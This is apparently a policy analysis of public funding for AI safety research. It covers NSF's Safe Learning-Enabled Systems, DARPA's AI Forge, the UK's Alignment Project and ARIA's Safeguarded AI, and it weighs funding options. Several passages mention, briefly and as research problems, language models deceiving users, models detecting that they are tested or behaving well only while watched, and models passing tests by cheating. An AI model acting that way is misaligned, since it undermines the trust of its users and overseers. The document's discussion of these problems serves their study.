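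A different disagreement concerns the robot project led by Nikolai Matni and George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania. They plan to test their methods on a four-legged search-and-rescue robot, according to *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023). They first train the robot on the worst conditions they can foresee. In use, it has to recognise conditions outside its training and balance caution against collecting new data for the next round of training. Matni also wants a theory of which data matter most for safety. For example, a robot learns more from slipping on a patch of oil than from a long walk on flat ground.

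A robot that doesn't fall over is both safer and more useful, and a theory of informative data could make training cheaper in general. Someone worried about accidents would reasonably call the project safety research, but someone worried about losing control of highly capable AI might not, because it does little to reveal whether a language model is deceiving its users.

The classification of a single large award can also change the total for safety research. In 2025 NSF announced $100 million for five AI institutes and a coordination hub, an average of at most $20 million per institute. One institute, led by Brown University, studies AI assistants, including their safety and their ability to adapt. If it received an average share, counting it as safety research would add more to the total than the first 11 Safe Learning-Enabled Systems projects combined, which received $10.9 million from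 NSF and its philanthropic partners.

### The safety share of NSF's AI money

The Federation of American Scientists made the best available estimate of how much NSF AI funding goes to safety research. It searched for AI awards from NSF's computing directorate in FY2018 to FY2022, drew a random sample of 100 a year, discarded those that were not about AI, and sorted the rest by main and secondary purpose. Awards mainly for robustness and safety received about 6 percent of the AI money, while those for interpretability and fairness received about 2 percent each. Privacy's share rose from under 1 percent to 5 or 6 percent.

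Awards mainly for robustness, safety or interpretability, a narrow definition of safety, add up to 8 percent. The federation put the share at 18 percent under a broader definition, which includes any award at least partly focused on those areas or on fairness or privacy.

These shares cover only the computing directorate, which had 54 percent of NSF's AI money in the FY2024 plan. The narrow share of NSF's total AI funding would be about 4 percent if the other directorates funded no safety research, and 8 percent if they funded it at the same rate as the computing directorate. The table applies both assumptions to the $636 million planned for FY2024.

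| Definition | Share of computing directorate's AI money, FY2018–2022 | Implied share of all NSF AI money | Amount at the FY2024 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: mainly robustness, safety or interpretability | 8% | 4–8% | $27–51 million |
| Broad: also fairness, privacy and partial focus | 18% | 10–18% | $62–114 million |

The true figure is probably toward the lower end of each range, because biologists and geoscientists mostly apply AI rather than study its safety. But it should be somewhat above the minimum, because engineers study the safe control of machines.

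Around 2023, programmes devoted to trustworthy AI, including research on fairness, received only about $20 million of the nearly $800 million NSF spent on AI each year, or 2.5 percent. A good part of NSF's safety research is therefore funded through general competitions, and a count of dedicated programmes would miss it.

The sample is small, with at most 100 AI awards a year, so the 2 percent for interpretability represents no more than about ten awards of average size over five years. The trends are even less certain. The federation found that the combined share of all four areas stayed between roughly 10 and 15 percent while privacy gained about five points. Either the other areas' shares fell or the sample was too small to show what happened.

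Neither definition isolates research on the risks of the most advanced models. Even in the first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, only two of the 11 project titles refer to AI that generates content. Most of the others concern robots, vehicles, power systems or reinforcement learning. Counting only work on large language models and their successors would give a share well below 4 percent.

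### Comparison with AI research as a whole

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that safety made up 2 percent of all AI research, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype a new study finds little research*. For papers by American authors from 2017 to 2021, the figure was 5 percent. NSF's narrow share of 4 to 8 percent covers almost the same years, so the agency was probably about as interested in safety as American researchers were, or slightly more. The comparison is rough because NSF's figure is a share of funding and Georgetown's is a share of papers, which often appear years after the grant.

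The Emerging Technology Observatory's definition also seems fairly broad. In its newer figures, published in *AI safety*, the car-parts maker Bosch is among the ten companies with the most safety articles from 2019 to 2024. Universities dominate the list of organisations, and Carnegie Mellon had 646 articles, about twice as many as Microsoft. This suggests that the kind of institution NSF funds does much of the published work.

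*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) gives a higher estimate for generative AI. It identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, or 12 percent. That is closer to NSF's share under a broad definition of safety research, and reliability is also a broad category.

Interest in safety research has grown quickly since the period covered by the NSF estimate. At the three main machine-learning conferences, safety papers rose from 1 percent of accepted papers in 2022 to 8 percent in 2026, under a definition that excludes fairness and most work on ordinary reliability. University researchers have probably sent NSF more safety proposals as a result, but the agency has also asked to move AI money towards biology and other sciences, so the safety share of its AI funding could now be higher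 or lower than in FY2022. Repeating the federation's count for FY2023 to FY2026 would mean reading about 400 abstracts, which would take one person less than a week at five minutes each.

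## Running a grant programme for AI safety

NSF can fund more AI safety research than its general competitions produce by holding a competition for safety alone. It has done this in two different ways. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, launched in 2023, was a conventional grant programme with two private donors. AI Forge, launched in 2026, is a joint programme with the defence research agency DARPA, and AI companies help choose the research questions.

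### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

In February 2023 NSF invited proposals for making learning-enabled systems safe, together with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied much of Open Philanthropy's money. A learning-enabled system is any system with a machine-learning component, such as a self-driving car or a program that helps manage a power grid. The solicitation, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), covers crashes, wrong predictions and silent failures, such as unjustified confidence in an unfamiliar situation. It also includes "competently achieving unintended objectives", which means that a capable system pursues the wrong goal well.

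Developers usually judge a model by its score on a fixed set of test examples. NSF wanted stronger evidence because a system in use may face conditions unlike any test example. The agency accepted, though, that checking every possible input may be impossible. Applicants had to say in plain English what safe behaviour meant for their system and under which conditions they expected it. They also had to propose a way to measure how far the system achieved it, and a plan for checking that method with simulations, prototypes and actual systems.

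Suppose a team is building a delivery robot that recognises pedestrians with a neural network. The team might define safety as stopping at least a metre from any person in 99.99 percent of encounters, on pavements and in daylight. A high score on a standard set of pedestrian photographs would not be enough to show this, so the team could search thousands of simulated streets for the situations most likely to make the robot fail, then repeat the worst of them with a real robot.

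NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked a section on any of these points. It also refused to fund projects that would make a system safer mainly by improving its ordinary performance, such as its accuracy on standard tasks. That rule is close to the test Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed for separating safety from capability. NSF also excluded research on protecting AI systems from attackers.

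#### Money and selection

NSF planned to spend $10 million on the programme in each of FY2023 and FY2024. The FY2024 amount was 1.6 percent of the agency's planned AI funding for that year. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, a quarter of the planned $20 million total. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. The larger projects had to include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system. Researchers could apply in two rounds, in May 2023 and January 2024.

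Only American universities and nonprofit research organisations could apply. NSF ran its usual peer review, with extra criteria for the safety evidence, and decided which proposals to fund. The donors could watch the process and read the proposals and unsigned reviews, and they receive the projects' reports. The donors' employees could not take part in any proposal, even by writing a letter of support. NSF offered no computing time or access to companies' models, so teams had to pay for these from their awards or use what they already had.

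#### The projects and their results

By December 2023 NSF had chosen 11 projects worth $10.9 million, slightly more than the nine awards and $10 million it had planned for the first round. A Princeton team proposed a supervisor program that monitors a robot and intervenes before the robot acts unsafely. University of Virginia researchers planned to generate rare but realistic traffic situations that make self-driving software fail, and then correct the software. Researchers at Virginia Tech and Berkeley worked on power systems during extreme events, and a Wisconsin team studied how a model can recognise data unlike its training data.

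Only two projects were mainly about generative AI. Harvard researchers sought mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT would behave as intended. A team from UCLA and the University of Illinois planned to develop algorithms that check and enforce safety rules while an AI system produces its output step by step.

The evidence NSF required probably helps explain this mix. An engineer can define a safe distance for a robot or a safe voltage for a power line, but nobody has an equally precise definition of a chatbot that does not mislead its users. Even for robots, applicants had some freedom to interpret NSF's request for "end-to-end" safety. Many people take the term to mean a guarantee for the whole system rather than its parts, but Nikolai Matni of the University of Pennsylvania told Mallon that his team took it to mean the whole process from design to use and back again.

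Teams must name NSF, the donors and the grant number in their papers, so anyone can collect the projects' publications. However, the number of papers will not show whether the programme worked. NSF set itself the harder test of whether developers of future systems can explain why a system is safe to use in unpredictable conditions and support the explanation with rigorous evidence. An excellent paper that proves a theorem about simplified robots may not help developers do this.

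It is also early to judge the programme's results. A three-year project that started at the end of 2023 is only now finishing, and its final report and public summary are due within 120 days of the grant ending. The four-year projects can run until late 2027.

NSF has since archived the solicitation without giving a reason. The simplest explanation is that the agency set up the programme for two fiscal years and both deadlines have passed, though this doesn't explain why NSF decided not to continue it.

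### AI Forge

DARPA and NSF announced AI Forge on 1 June 2026, in collaboration with NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. AI Forge's purpose is national security. The agencies want AI that is reliable in high-stakes settings, understandable to its operators and secure against an enemy.

I am only partly convinced by DARPA's claim that companies have underexplored many of these problems because solving them has no immediate commercial use. Any company that sells AI to banks or hospitals wants it to be reliable and hard to attack, and frontier companies do their own research on how their models work. The argument is stronger for problems specific to the military, such as defending against an opponent who studies a system for months to deceive it.

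Eight frontier companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence organisations helped write the programme's 15 research challenges. The challenges fall into three areas, interpretability, control and resistance to attack, and the agencies plan to revisit them every six months. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems would have rejected a project on defending language models against malicious users. Such a project now fits one of the three areas, but one on safer power grids would have to be connected to one of the 15 challenges.

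#### How a university gets an award

Universities, companies and government bodies belong to a forum that funds and guides the research. A nonprofit, Riverside Research, administers it. The process differs a good deal from an NSF grant competition, judging by GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, published by the company that runs the programme's online platform:

1. A university joins the forum and submits a summary of at most five pages, on one of the challenges.
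2. The AI Forge Governing Council chooses which teams may present their ideas at a "Pitch Day".
3. The council selects the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each university.
4. The team works for 12 months and then demonstrates its results to the council.

DARPA wants such subcontracts signed quickly. Its request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), asked universities whether they had ever signed one within 30 days.

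Each university may submit only one summary per cycle. Carnegie Mellon, a leading publisher of safety research, gets the same single entry as a university with one researcher in the field, although its staff can also join other universities' teams. The rule keeps the number of entries manageable, but it leaves much of the selection to university administrators, who may not be experts in AI safety. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request, and 129 institutions had joined the forum by late August. If all 129 applied and ten won, 8 percent would succeed, compared with about one in five university proposals at NSF.

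The lead researcher and any co-leaders must be American citizens or permanent residents. Someone on a temporary work visa may be the technical lead but cannot formally lead the project. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must complete extra forms. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems set conditions for institutions but did not restrict researchers by citizenship.

#### Money, models and licences

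DARPA told universities to expect awards of $750,000 to $3 million or more, for up to a year. In the first cycle the limit was $1.5 million, including overheads. Projects also receive compute in addition to the award, as cloud computing or credits for using companies' models, and there is no fixed ceiling for a project.

This could give academics access to much better models than they can normally afford. It may help interpretability research less, because commercial services usually hide a model's internal calculations. Unless companies grant deeper access, interpretability researchers will have to work on open models.

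Participants are expected to share their results, preferably under an open-source licence. DARPA told universities not to respond if they could not accept shared intellectual property. Open licences let anyone use, check and build on the software. That includes foreign developers, which is odd for a national-security programme but sensible if the aim is to spread safety methods.

The total budget appears to be $40 million, according to a Defense Department announcement republished by The St Kitts Nevis Observer. The announcement gives neither the period covered nor each agency's share. At the first cycle's limit per award, $40 million would cover 26 awards, before administrative costs. If the agencies made ten such awards a year, the money would last less than three years. The department dedicated $200 million to automated laboratories in the same announcement.

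The first AI Forge competition has closed, and the schedule for the next has not been announced, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. In late August the platform listed no active projects or published outcomes. The programme pages of DARPA and NSF don't name any winners either, so AI Forge can so far be judged only on its design.

### A research institute as a third design

NSF can also support a large, lasting group instead of many separate projects. In May 2023, NSF and NIST created the AI Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society, which the University of Maryland leads with partners including George Washington University and Morgan State University. Its researchers study how people affected by AI can help design and govern it, and what makes their trust in a system justified. The institute's $20 million is as much as NSF planned to spend on the whole Safe Learning-Enabled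 Systems programme.

An institute can start new projects and drop old ones without a new competition each time. It can also bring together lawyers, social scientists and engineers, who would struggle to win a joint grant from a programme that requires a plan for proving or testing the safety of a machine-learning system. But NSF risks a large sum on a single group of people. Someone mainly worried about losing control of advanced AI might also object that most of the institute's subjects fall outside a narrow definition of safety.

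### Choosing the terms

#### A broad or a narrow definition

A broad definition of AI safety attracts more applicants and leaves room for problems the funder has not thought of. It also suits a field where few officials can predict which projects will produce methods that work elsewhere. For example, research on how a robot recognises unfamiliar ground may lead to a method that also works for language models.

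An open competition judged on rigour may send most of the money to problems that already have large research communities. Control engineers have studied the safety of machines for decades and know how to write a strong proposal about it. Research on whether a language model is deceiving its users had far fewer experienced applicants in 2023. The established field therefore has an advantage, even if the newer one needs the money more.

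AI Forge's list of challenges reduces this problem by specifying what the funder wants. But the list's quality depends on who wrote it, and the companies that contributed have an interest in which weaknesses receive attention. DARPA tells companies that the programme will let them help shape the infrastructure for verifying the next generation of AI systems. Their knowledge is valuable, but they would also be helping to design the tests for their own products.

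A reasonable compromise is to define the failure narrowly and leave the method open. NSF could ask for ways to detect deception by a language model, for example, and let applicants decide whether to examine the model's internal calculations, its behaviour or its training. Howell and her colleagues found that companies in Air Force competitions did better when officials did not specify the technology.

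#### Outside donors

A donor can persuade an agency to try something new by sharing the cost. Open Philanthropy's $5 million redirected three times that amount to safety if NSF would otherwise have spent its $15 million on ordinary computing research, but the effect was much smaller if NSF would have funded many of the same teams through its general programmes.

The rules that kept the donors out of the decisions protected the programme from private influence, but they also limited what the donors could achieve. Open Philanthropy made its grant as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. At the first round's average of $991,000 a project, $5 million would have paid for five projects that Open Philanthropy chose itself. If the full $20 million had funded the same mix of projects as the first round, it would have paid for about 20, three or four of them on generative AI.

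By this crude count, the donors gained little from going through NSF. But it leaves out the value of the other projects, and an NSF programme may attract professors who would never apply to a private foundation. The donors could also read the proposals that NSF turned down, which would help them find good work to fund directly.

Companies have a different role in AI Forge, where they offer models, computing and expertise. DARPA warned universities that company representatives might read their responses to its request for information. A researcher with an original idea has to weigh access to better models against the risk that a company could see the idea early and pursue it faster.

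#### Short or long awards

The table compares the size of the awards. The first row is an average and the next three are upper limits.

| Award | Total | Period | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average NSF research grant, FY2025 plan | $577,000 | 3 years | $192,000 |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, smaller projects | $800,000 | 3 years | $267,000 |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, larger projects | $1.5 million | 4 years | $375,000 |
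| AI Forge, first cycle | $1.5 million plus compute | 1 year | $1.5 million |
| Trustworthy AI institute | $20 million | about 5 years | about $4 million |

AI Forge can pay four times as much a year as the larger awards in the older programme, so a team can hire engineers and run bigger experiments. It can also change direction quickly. A team that applied to NSF in May 2023 wrote its plan two months after OpenAI released GPT-4 and may still be carrying out that plan in 2027. If progress continues at the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic, a four-year award made today would span as much change as eight years used to bring.

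A professor cannot promise a new doctoral student a place with only 12 months of funding, and recruiting a postdoctoral researcher can easily take six months. One-year awards therefore favour groups that already have the right people and do little to enlarge the field. This is a serious drawback for NSF, whose funding matters most for training people.

An agency could fund students and researchers for four years, review their research questions and the AI models they study every year, and provide a separate allowance for compute. NSF already pays its X-Labs teams in stages. But annual reviews take staff time, and NSF has lost a third of its staff.

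#### A civilian or a security sponsor

DARPA brought eight leading AI companies and more than 15 defence and intelligence organisations into one discussion, which NSF would probably have found hard to do alone. The organisations that need the results also take part from the start. A commander who relies on an AI system in battle has a strong reason to care whether it fails in unfamiliar conditions. Defence money may also be safer politically. NSF itself has stressed its contribution to security. The head of its technology directorate spoke at a Washington meeting on the agency's national-security mission shortly before the President proposed the FY2027 cuts, according to The Cipher Brief.

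A civilian programme can study harms that matter little to an army. NSF's 2023 solicitation named medicine, criminal justice and finance among the relevant areas. A civilian programme can also employ the best researchers regardless of nationality, which matters in a field that recruits worldwide.

The sponsors may also differ about what counts as success. DARPA hopes AI Forge will lead federal agencies and industry to adopt AI faster. If a tool made a military system trustworthy enough to deploy, DARPA would count that as a success, but someone worried about the spread of AI in warfare would count it as a harm. Civilian sponsors face the same conflict over AI in hospitals or self-driving cars, though the consequences are usually less severe.

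### How these programmes can fail

#### Relabelled projects

NSF's required sections make it harder to present existing work as safety research, because a team has to write a safety plan as well as an introduction that uses safety terms. A group that wants to build a better robot can still define safety as not falling over and continue largely the same work.

The clearest sign that a project was relabelled as safety research would be a final report that mainly describes higher accuracy or faster learning and never returns to the failure the team promised to prevent. An evaluator could look earlier by comparing each award with the same researcher's grants and papers from the previous three years. An unchanged subject should prompt a closer reading, but it is not proof, since some applicants were already doing safety research.

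A programme can also fail even if every project is genuine safety research, because NSF might have funded the same proposals through its general competitions. In that case, the general competitions would make fewer safety awards once the new programme began, and the total would hardly change. This is worth checking for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, because NSF has funded so much safety research through its general competitions.

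AI Forge has a similar problem because its teams finish with a demonstration to the council, and an impressive new ability is easier to demonstrate than a failure that did not happen. The council could guard against this by asking each team to show how often the original and improved systems fail under the same conditions, and whether a newer model would have done as well without the team's method.

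#### A single round of funding

Safe Learning-Enabled Systems had two deadlines less than eight months apart. Many good applicants need more than two attempts to win an NSF award, and anyone who first applied in January 2024 could not revise and resubmit a rejected proposal. When their grants end, the winners will also have trained people and built equipment but have no programme to apply to for more funding.

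A short programme can still be useful if it draws researchers into a subject and other funders keep them there. One could check this by following the first 11 teams for two or three years after their grants end. If most of their new papers and grants are about something else, the programme drew them in only temporarily. Their students' later careers would be equally informative, and probably more important.

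AI Forge is meant to hold a new competition about every six months, and rejected teams may try again if their ideas fit the new challenges. Its weakness is that the new challenges may leave out a subject on which a team has made progress. Early warning signs would be a long gap before the second competition, or a second round in which none of the first winners can continue their work.

#### Research on outdated models

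A method that identifies false answers from a 2023 chatbot may fail on a current one, which makes different mistakes and may detect that it is being tested. Researchers often have good reasons to choose an older model, including cost and the need to repeat an experiment exactly. Some results, such as a sound theorem about unfamiliar data, also remain valid after newer models are released.

An evaluator can measure how far experimental work lags behind current models by counting the months between the release of the newest model in a paper and the paper's publication. If the gap grows from year to year, the programme is falling behind. NSF requires larger projects to test an actual system, but that system can be an old one. AI Forge's computing credits should help, but only if companies include their latest models and keep them available long enough for others to repeat the experiments.

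A better check is to run the finished method again on a new model. The funder could reserve perhaps 5 percent of each award for an independent team to do this a year after the project ends. On a $1.5 million award, that would be $75,000, enough for a modest test with existing software. If the method no longer works, the result is still useful because developers know not to rely on it.

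## Choosing between more, less and different funding

A government that pays for AI research can increase funding across the board, cut funding to slow capabilities progress, move money towards safety research, attach safety conditions to grants and computing time, or pay for results through prizes and purchase commitments. It can also combine these options. The table gives the likely effect of each for a funder of NSF's present size.

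| Option | Pace of capabilities | AI safety | Other aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| More for all AI research | Faster by days or weeks, mostly years later | Small gain, because most grants go to other subjects | More trained researchers |
| Cuts meant as a brake | Slower by days or weeks | A loss, unless the funder spares safety grants | Fewer students, less open research |
| Money moved towards safety | Little change | The largest gain, if enough good researchers apply | Less for other AI research |
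| Safety conditions on grants and computing | Almost none | A modest gain, among recipients only | More paperwork |
| Prizes and purchase commitments | Depends on the goal | A gain where outsiders can test the result | Little training of students |

### The case for spending more

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank on technology and national security, has made the clearest call for more total funding. SCSP (2024) estimated federal spending on AI research at about $3 billion a year and urged the government to raise it to the $32 billion that a national commission had recommended. Its best argument is that companies invest where they expect a return, so slow research with widely shared benefits needs long-term public funding. It also pointed to China, where the government was raising research spending, subsidising computing power and giving companies data to train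 models.

SCSP's historical evidence is weaker. It credits NSF's support for reinforcement learning in the 1980s with helping make chatbots possible, though the Air Force paid for the early years of that work. NSF's current grants probably shift the timing of AI capabilities by days or weeks, but the $32 billion target is more than half of what the five leading AI companies spent on research in 2025. Public money on that scale could speed up capabilities noticeably if much of it went to general methods, so the small effect of today's budget is not evidence that a tenfold increase would be harmless.

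The Trump administration made its own case for growth in July 2025. Its plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), begins with the claim that America must have the most powerful AI systems. The administration wants agencies to prioritize research that might advance capabilities through "new and transformative paradigms", much as language models did. The plan includes no funding figure, and the President's budget requests would cut NSF by more than half.

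*Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the plan also does not mention immigration. Google and many others had told the government that the country needs foreign researchers to keep its lead. The omission weakens the case for increasing funding, because when skilled people are scarce, part of any extra grant money goes into higher pay.

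Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, argued in the White House report *Science: A New Golden Age* (Kratsios, 2026) for spending federal research money differently. American companies spend about $700 billion a year on research and development, more than three times what government and higher education spend together. Kratsios concluded that federal agencies should concentrate on foundational research, where the benefits come late and no single company can capture them. In the accompanying FY2028 budget memo, he and the White House budget director recommended using AI for scientific discovery instead of "crowding subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant".

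Public funding that followed that advice would do little to speed up general AI capabilities. The memo doesn't make AI safety a separate priority, although it favours related subjects such as the mathematics of control. But Kratsios's own test is whether industry is unlikely to do the work by itself, and that test would justify funding a lot of safety research.

### Developing protection before danger

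Differential technology development means trying to change the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002). He doubted that anyone could stop a technology with large commercial potential, at least if it required no rare materials or large factories, but he thought governments could still slow the most dangerous technologies and speed up those that reduce the danger. With nanotechnology, for example, he wanted defences in place before many countries had the weapons.

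Jonas Sandbrink and four colleagues developed the idea for research funders and regulators in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They described three kinds of protective technology, all of which have counterparts in AI. A safety technology, such as a method that stops a model from deceiving its users, makes the dangerous technology itself less risky. A defensive technology, such as a firewall that AI hackers cannot break, limits the harm without changing the dangerous technology. A substitute provides the same benefit with less risk. For example, a system that only designs drugs might replace a general one for that purpose.

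Bostrom's doubt about bans applies less to frontier AI than to many other technologies, because companies train the largest models on chips that only a few factories can make. A government that accepts this may prefer to regulate the chips. Research funding still affects the order of discoveries, and a simple formula shows what a funder should look for:

change in safety margin = s − c

Here s is how many days sooner a project brings protection, and c is how many days sooner it brings the danger. A project with an s of 30 and a c of 5 adds 25 days of protection before the danger arrives. Nobody can measure either number accurately in advance, but the formula shows why a capability side effect does not by itself make a safety project harmful.

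The main objection to funding safety research is that it may also speed up deployment. If a company is holding back a model only because it is unreliable, a method that fixes the fault would let the company release it. The administration sees this as a benefit. Its Action Plan supports research on interpretability, control and robustness because better understanding would let the United States use AI in defence and other areas where lives are at stake. Someone who fears military AI would count that earlier use as a harm.

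The objection is strongest for research that companies need before they can sell a product. It is much weaker for problems that customers never notice and companies have the least commercial reason to solve, such as whether a model behaves well only while its developers are watching.

### Cutting grants as a brake

Most people who want AI to slow down have directed their demands at companies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace in September 2026, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Senator Sanders and Representative Casar proposed banning companies from developing superintelligence. That month the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and allied organisations asked the Senate for binding standards and independent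 audits, in a letter that does not mention research funding.

In 2025, researchers at MIRI proposed an international agreement that would restrict some AI research as well as large training runs. A government that signed it could hardly keep funding the research it had agreed to stop. Their view provides the best argument for withholding public money from capability research: if nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, every better training method brings disaster closer, and taxpayers should not fund that research.

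Cutting grants, however, would do little to slow AI capabilities. Companies would continue most of the work, and they could hire or fund some of the academics who lost their grants. Other governments would also keep funding AI research. Britain, for example, is offering up to £40 million over six years for a new laboratory for fundamental AI research, plus computing time worth tens of millions, according to Computer Weekly's *UK lab gets funding to drive foundational AI research*.

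An across-the-board cut would also reduce funding for safety research. If NSF's AI budget fell from $965 million to $655 million and safety kept its estimated share of 4 to 8 percent, safety research would lose $12 million to $25 million a year. For comparison, Open Philanthropy, the largest private donor in the field, gave about $12 million in 2024 to technical projects on overseeing AI and aligning it (making it do what people intend), according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

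A cut to NSF's AI funding would increase the safety margin only if it delayed dangerous AI longer than it delayed protections against it. That is unlikely, because universities do a larger share of published safety research than of the work behind leading models. The cut could still increase the margin if most NSF safety grants, many of which concern robots and vehicles, offer little protection against advanced AI. Even then, the field would lose future safety researchers, since many of them first learn machine learning on grants for other research.

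A more careful version would keep funding safety research and applied science, and withhold money only from work on general capabilities, such as cheaper ways to train language models. This would avoid most of the direct loss to safety. But NSF would have to judge thousands of proposals by their likely side effects, and the same laboratories often do both kinds of research.

#### Whether a small delay is worth having

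Someone who expects a catastrophe can reply that even a short delay is valuable. If each extra year of preparation lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, a delay of 17 days would lower it by about 0.05 points. With 8 billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving 3.7 million lives, far more than most public programmes save.

The same reasoning applies to AI's benefits. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a 17-day delay would result in about 280,000 additional deaths. With these invented numbers, the delay is still clearly worthwhile, and would be even if preparation were only a tenth as effective as assumed.

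The argument for cutting NSF funding to gain time fails because it relies on people using the extra days to prepare, and a cut to university research removes some of the people who would do that work. It is a much better argument for slowing capability research at companies, or for withholding grants selectively, than for a smaller NSF.

Ending the government's endorsement of AI capability research might matter more than withdrawing the money. A government that funds more capable AI while asking other countries to slow down is not very convincing, and students take its grants as a sign that the work is desirable. But a budget cut would signal the change poorly. The administration has asked for a much smaller NSF while declaring that it wants to win the AI race, so foreign governments have no reason to read the cut as restraint. A published decision to stop funding general capability research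 would be clearer and would harm safety research less.

### Moving money towards safety

Spending more on safety has unusually wide support. In *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, ARI, a group that often criticises AI companies, welcomed the administration's call for major investment in interpretability, control and robustness. The plan's proposal for a DARPA programme on those subjects essentially became AI Forge.

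If NSF spent $700 million a year on AI and raised the safety share from 6 to 20 percent, safety research would gain $98 million a year, and 80 percent of the AI budget would still go to other work. It is harder to tell whether enough good researchers would apply, and the most useful evidence on that comes from Britain.

#### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026 the project had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, and Canadian and Australian public bodies also contribute. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and AISI can add computing time and advice from its researchers, according to AISI's *The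 Alignment Project*.

More than 800 applicants from 42 countries competed in the first round. AISI shortlisted 101 and chose 60, at most 7.5 percent of applicants. The average grant was about £450,000, so funding the other 41 shortlisted projects would have taken about £18 million more (roughly $25 million). To spend much more than that, AISI would have had to fund proposals it had rejected at the first stage. An extra $98 million a year might therefore be too much for a single competition. NSF could increase the sum over several years, as new researchers enter the field and rejected teams improve their plans.

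The projects are more varied than NSF's earlier safety awards. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The components communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how an AI system's behaviour changes with its incentives and with what its designers let it remember.

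One project shows how hard it is to keep c at zero. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose outcome researchers can predict statistically. Developers might use it to steer a model away from harmful solutions. The team will also test whether a related change to the transformer speeds up training and improves performance, which would help any developer.

The grants are less than a year old, so it is too early to judge their results. The programme's future is also unclear. In February the UK government promised a second round, due in the summer, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By August AISI thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

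A lack of money may not be the obstacle. In October the British government announced an additional £120 million for AISI, The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. But the institute also tests models and employs more than 100 technical staff, so outside researchers may receive only a small part of the money.

#### Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, is spending £59 million on a programme with a single aim. The original plan was for a "gatekeeper" AI to give mathematical guarantees about systems that run, for example, energy networks or clinical trials. ARIA set aside £18 million for a nonprofit to develop the machine learning this required, and paid up to five teams to prepare full proposals.

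In late 2025 ARIA cancelled that award. David Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He wrote that companies would soon develop many of the abilities he needed anyway, so a public team had much less to add. This is a rare case of a government funder giving up machine-learning research because its money would make little difference.

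ARIA was able to do this partly because of how it judges its work. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that an ARIA programme should aim for something unlikely to happen without the agency. NSF's two review criteria do not include this test. Adding it would help NSF avoid paying for what companies are about to do, although reviewers would often have to guess what companies are working on in secret.

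The programme now concentrates on open-source tools that let AI agents write software and prove that it meets a precise specification. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped a planned second phase on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading example was a provably secure firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. This defensive technology would be useful even if nobody learned how to align the most capable models.

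The results so far are preliminary. One team interviewed more than 80 people in the drug supply business and built mathematical models of how medicines reach patients. The first cybersecurity call closed on 1 July 2026. As of early December, ARIA had not named the winners, though it had opened another call with quarterly reviews. A demonstration on a critical system is still a goal.

Safeguarded AI is also intended to improve AI capabilities as a secondary effect. ARIA expects leading companies to train models with its tools, which would make those models better at formal reasoning. Dalrymple argued that such training is safer than the usual kind, because a proof must cover every case, while a model can pass an ordinary set of tests by cheating. He may be right, but learning to write provably correct software would also make a model a more capable programmer.

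The two British programmes carry different risks. AISI spread its money over 60 teams, so no single failure matters much, but it cannot easily redirect them all after a later discovery. ARIA put more than twice as much into one idea and could change course within weeks when the facts changed. Because the field moves so quickly, a funder would benefit from supporting both kinds of programme.

### Attaching safety conditions

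The Action Plan contains a good model for a safety condition. The plan would require every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers for signs of a biological attack. The government would enforce the rule instead of relying on promises. The condition is narrow, and an inspector can check whether a laboratory follows it.

An AI version might require grant holders who train a model with more than a set amount of compute to test it for dangerous abilities before they release it. Public computing centres are the best place for such a rule, because their staff can see how large each job is and could ask for a safety plan only from the few users who need it.

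Grant conditions bind only those who accept the money, and frontier companies would lose little by refusing it, so the conditions cannot slow them down. Conditions could stop a publicly funded group from releasing something dangerous, which may matter more as cheap models improve. The White House has more direct ways to reach companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the White House's AI task force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

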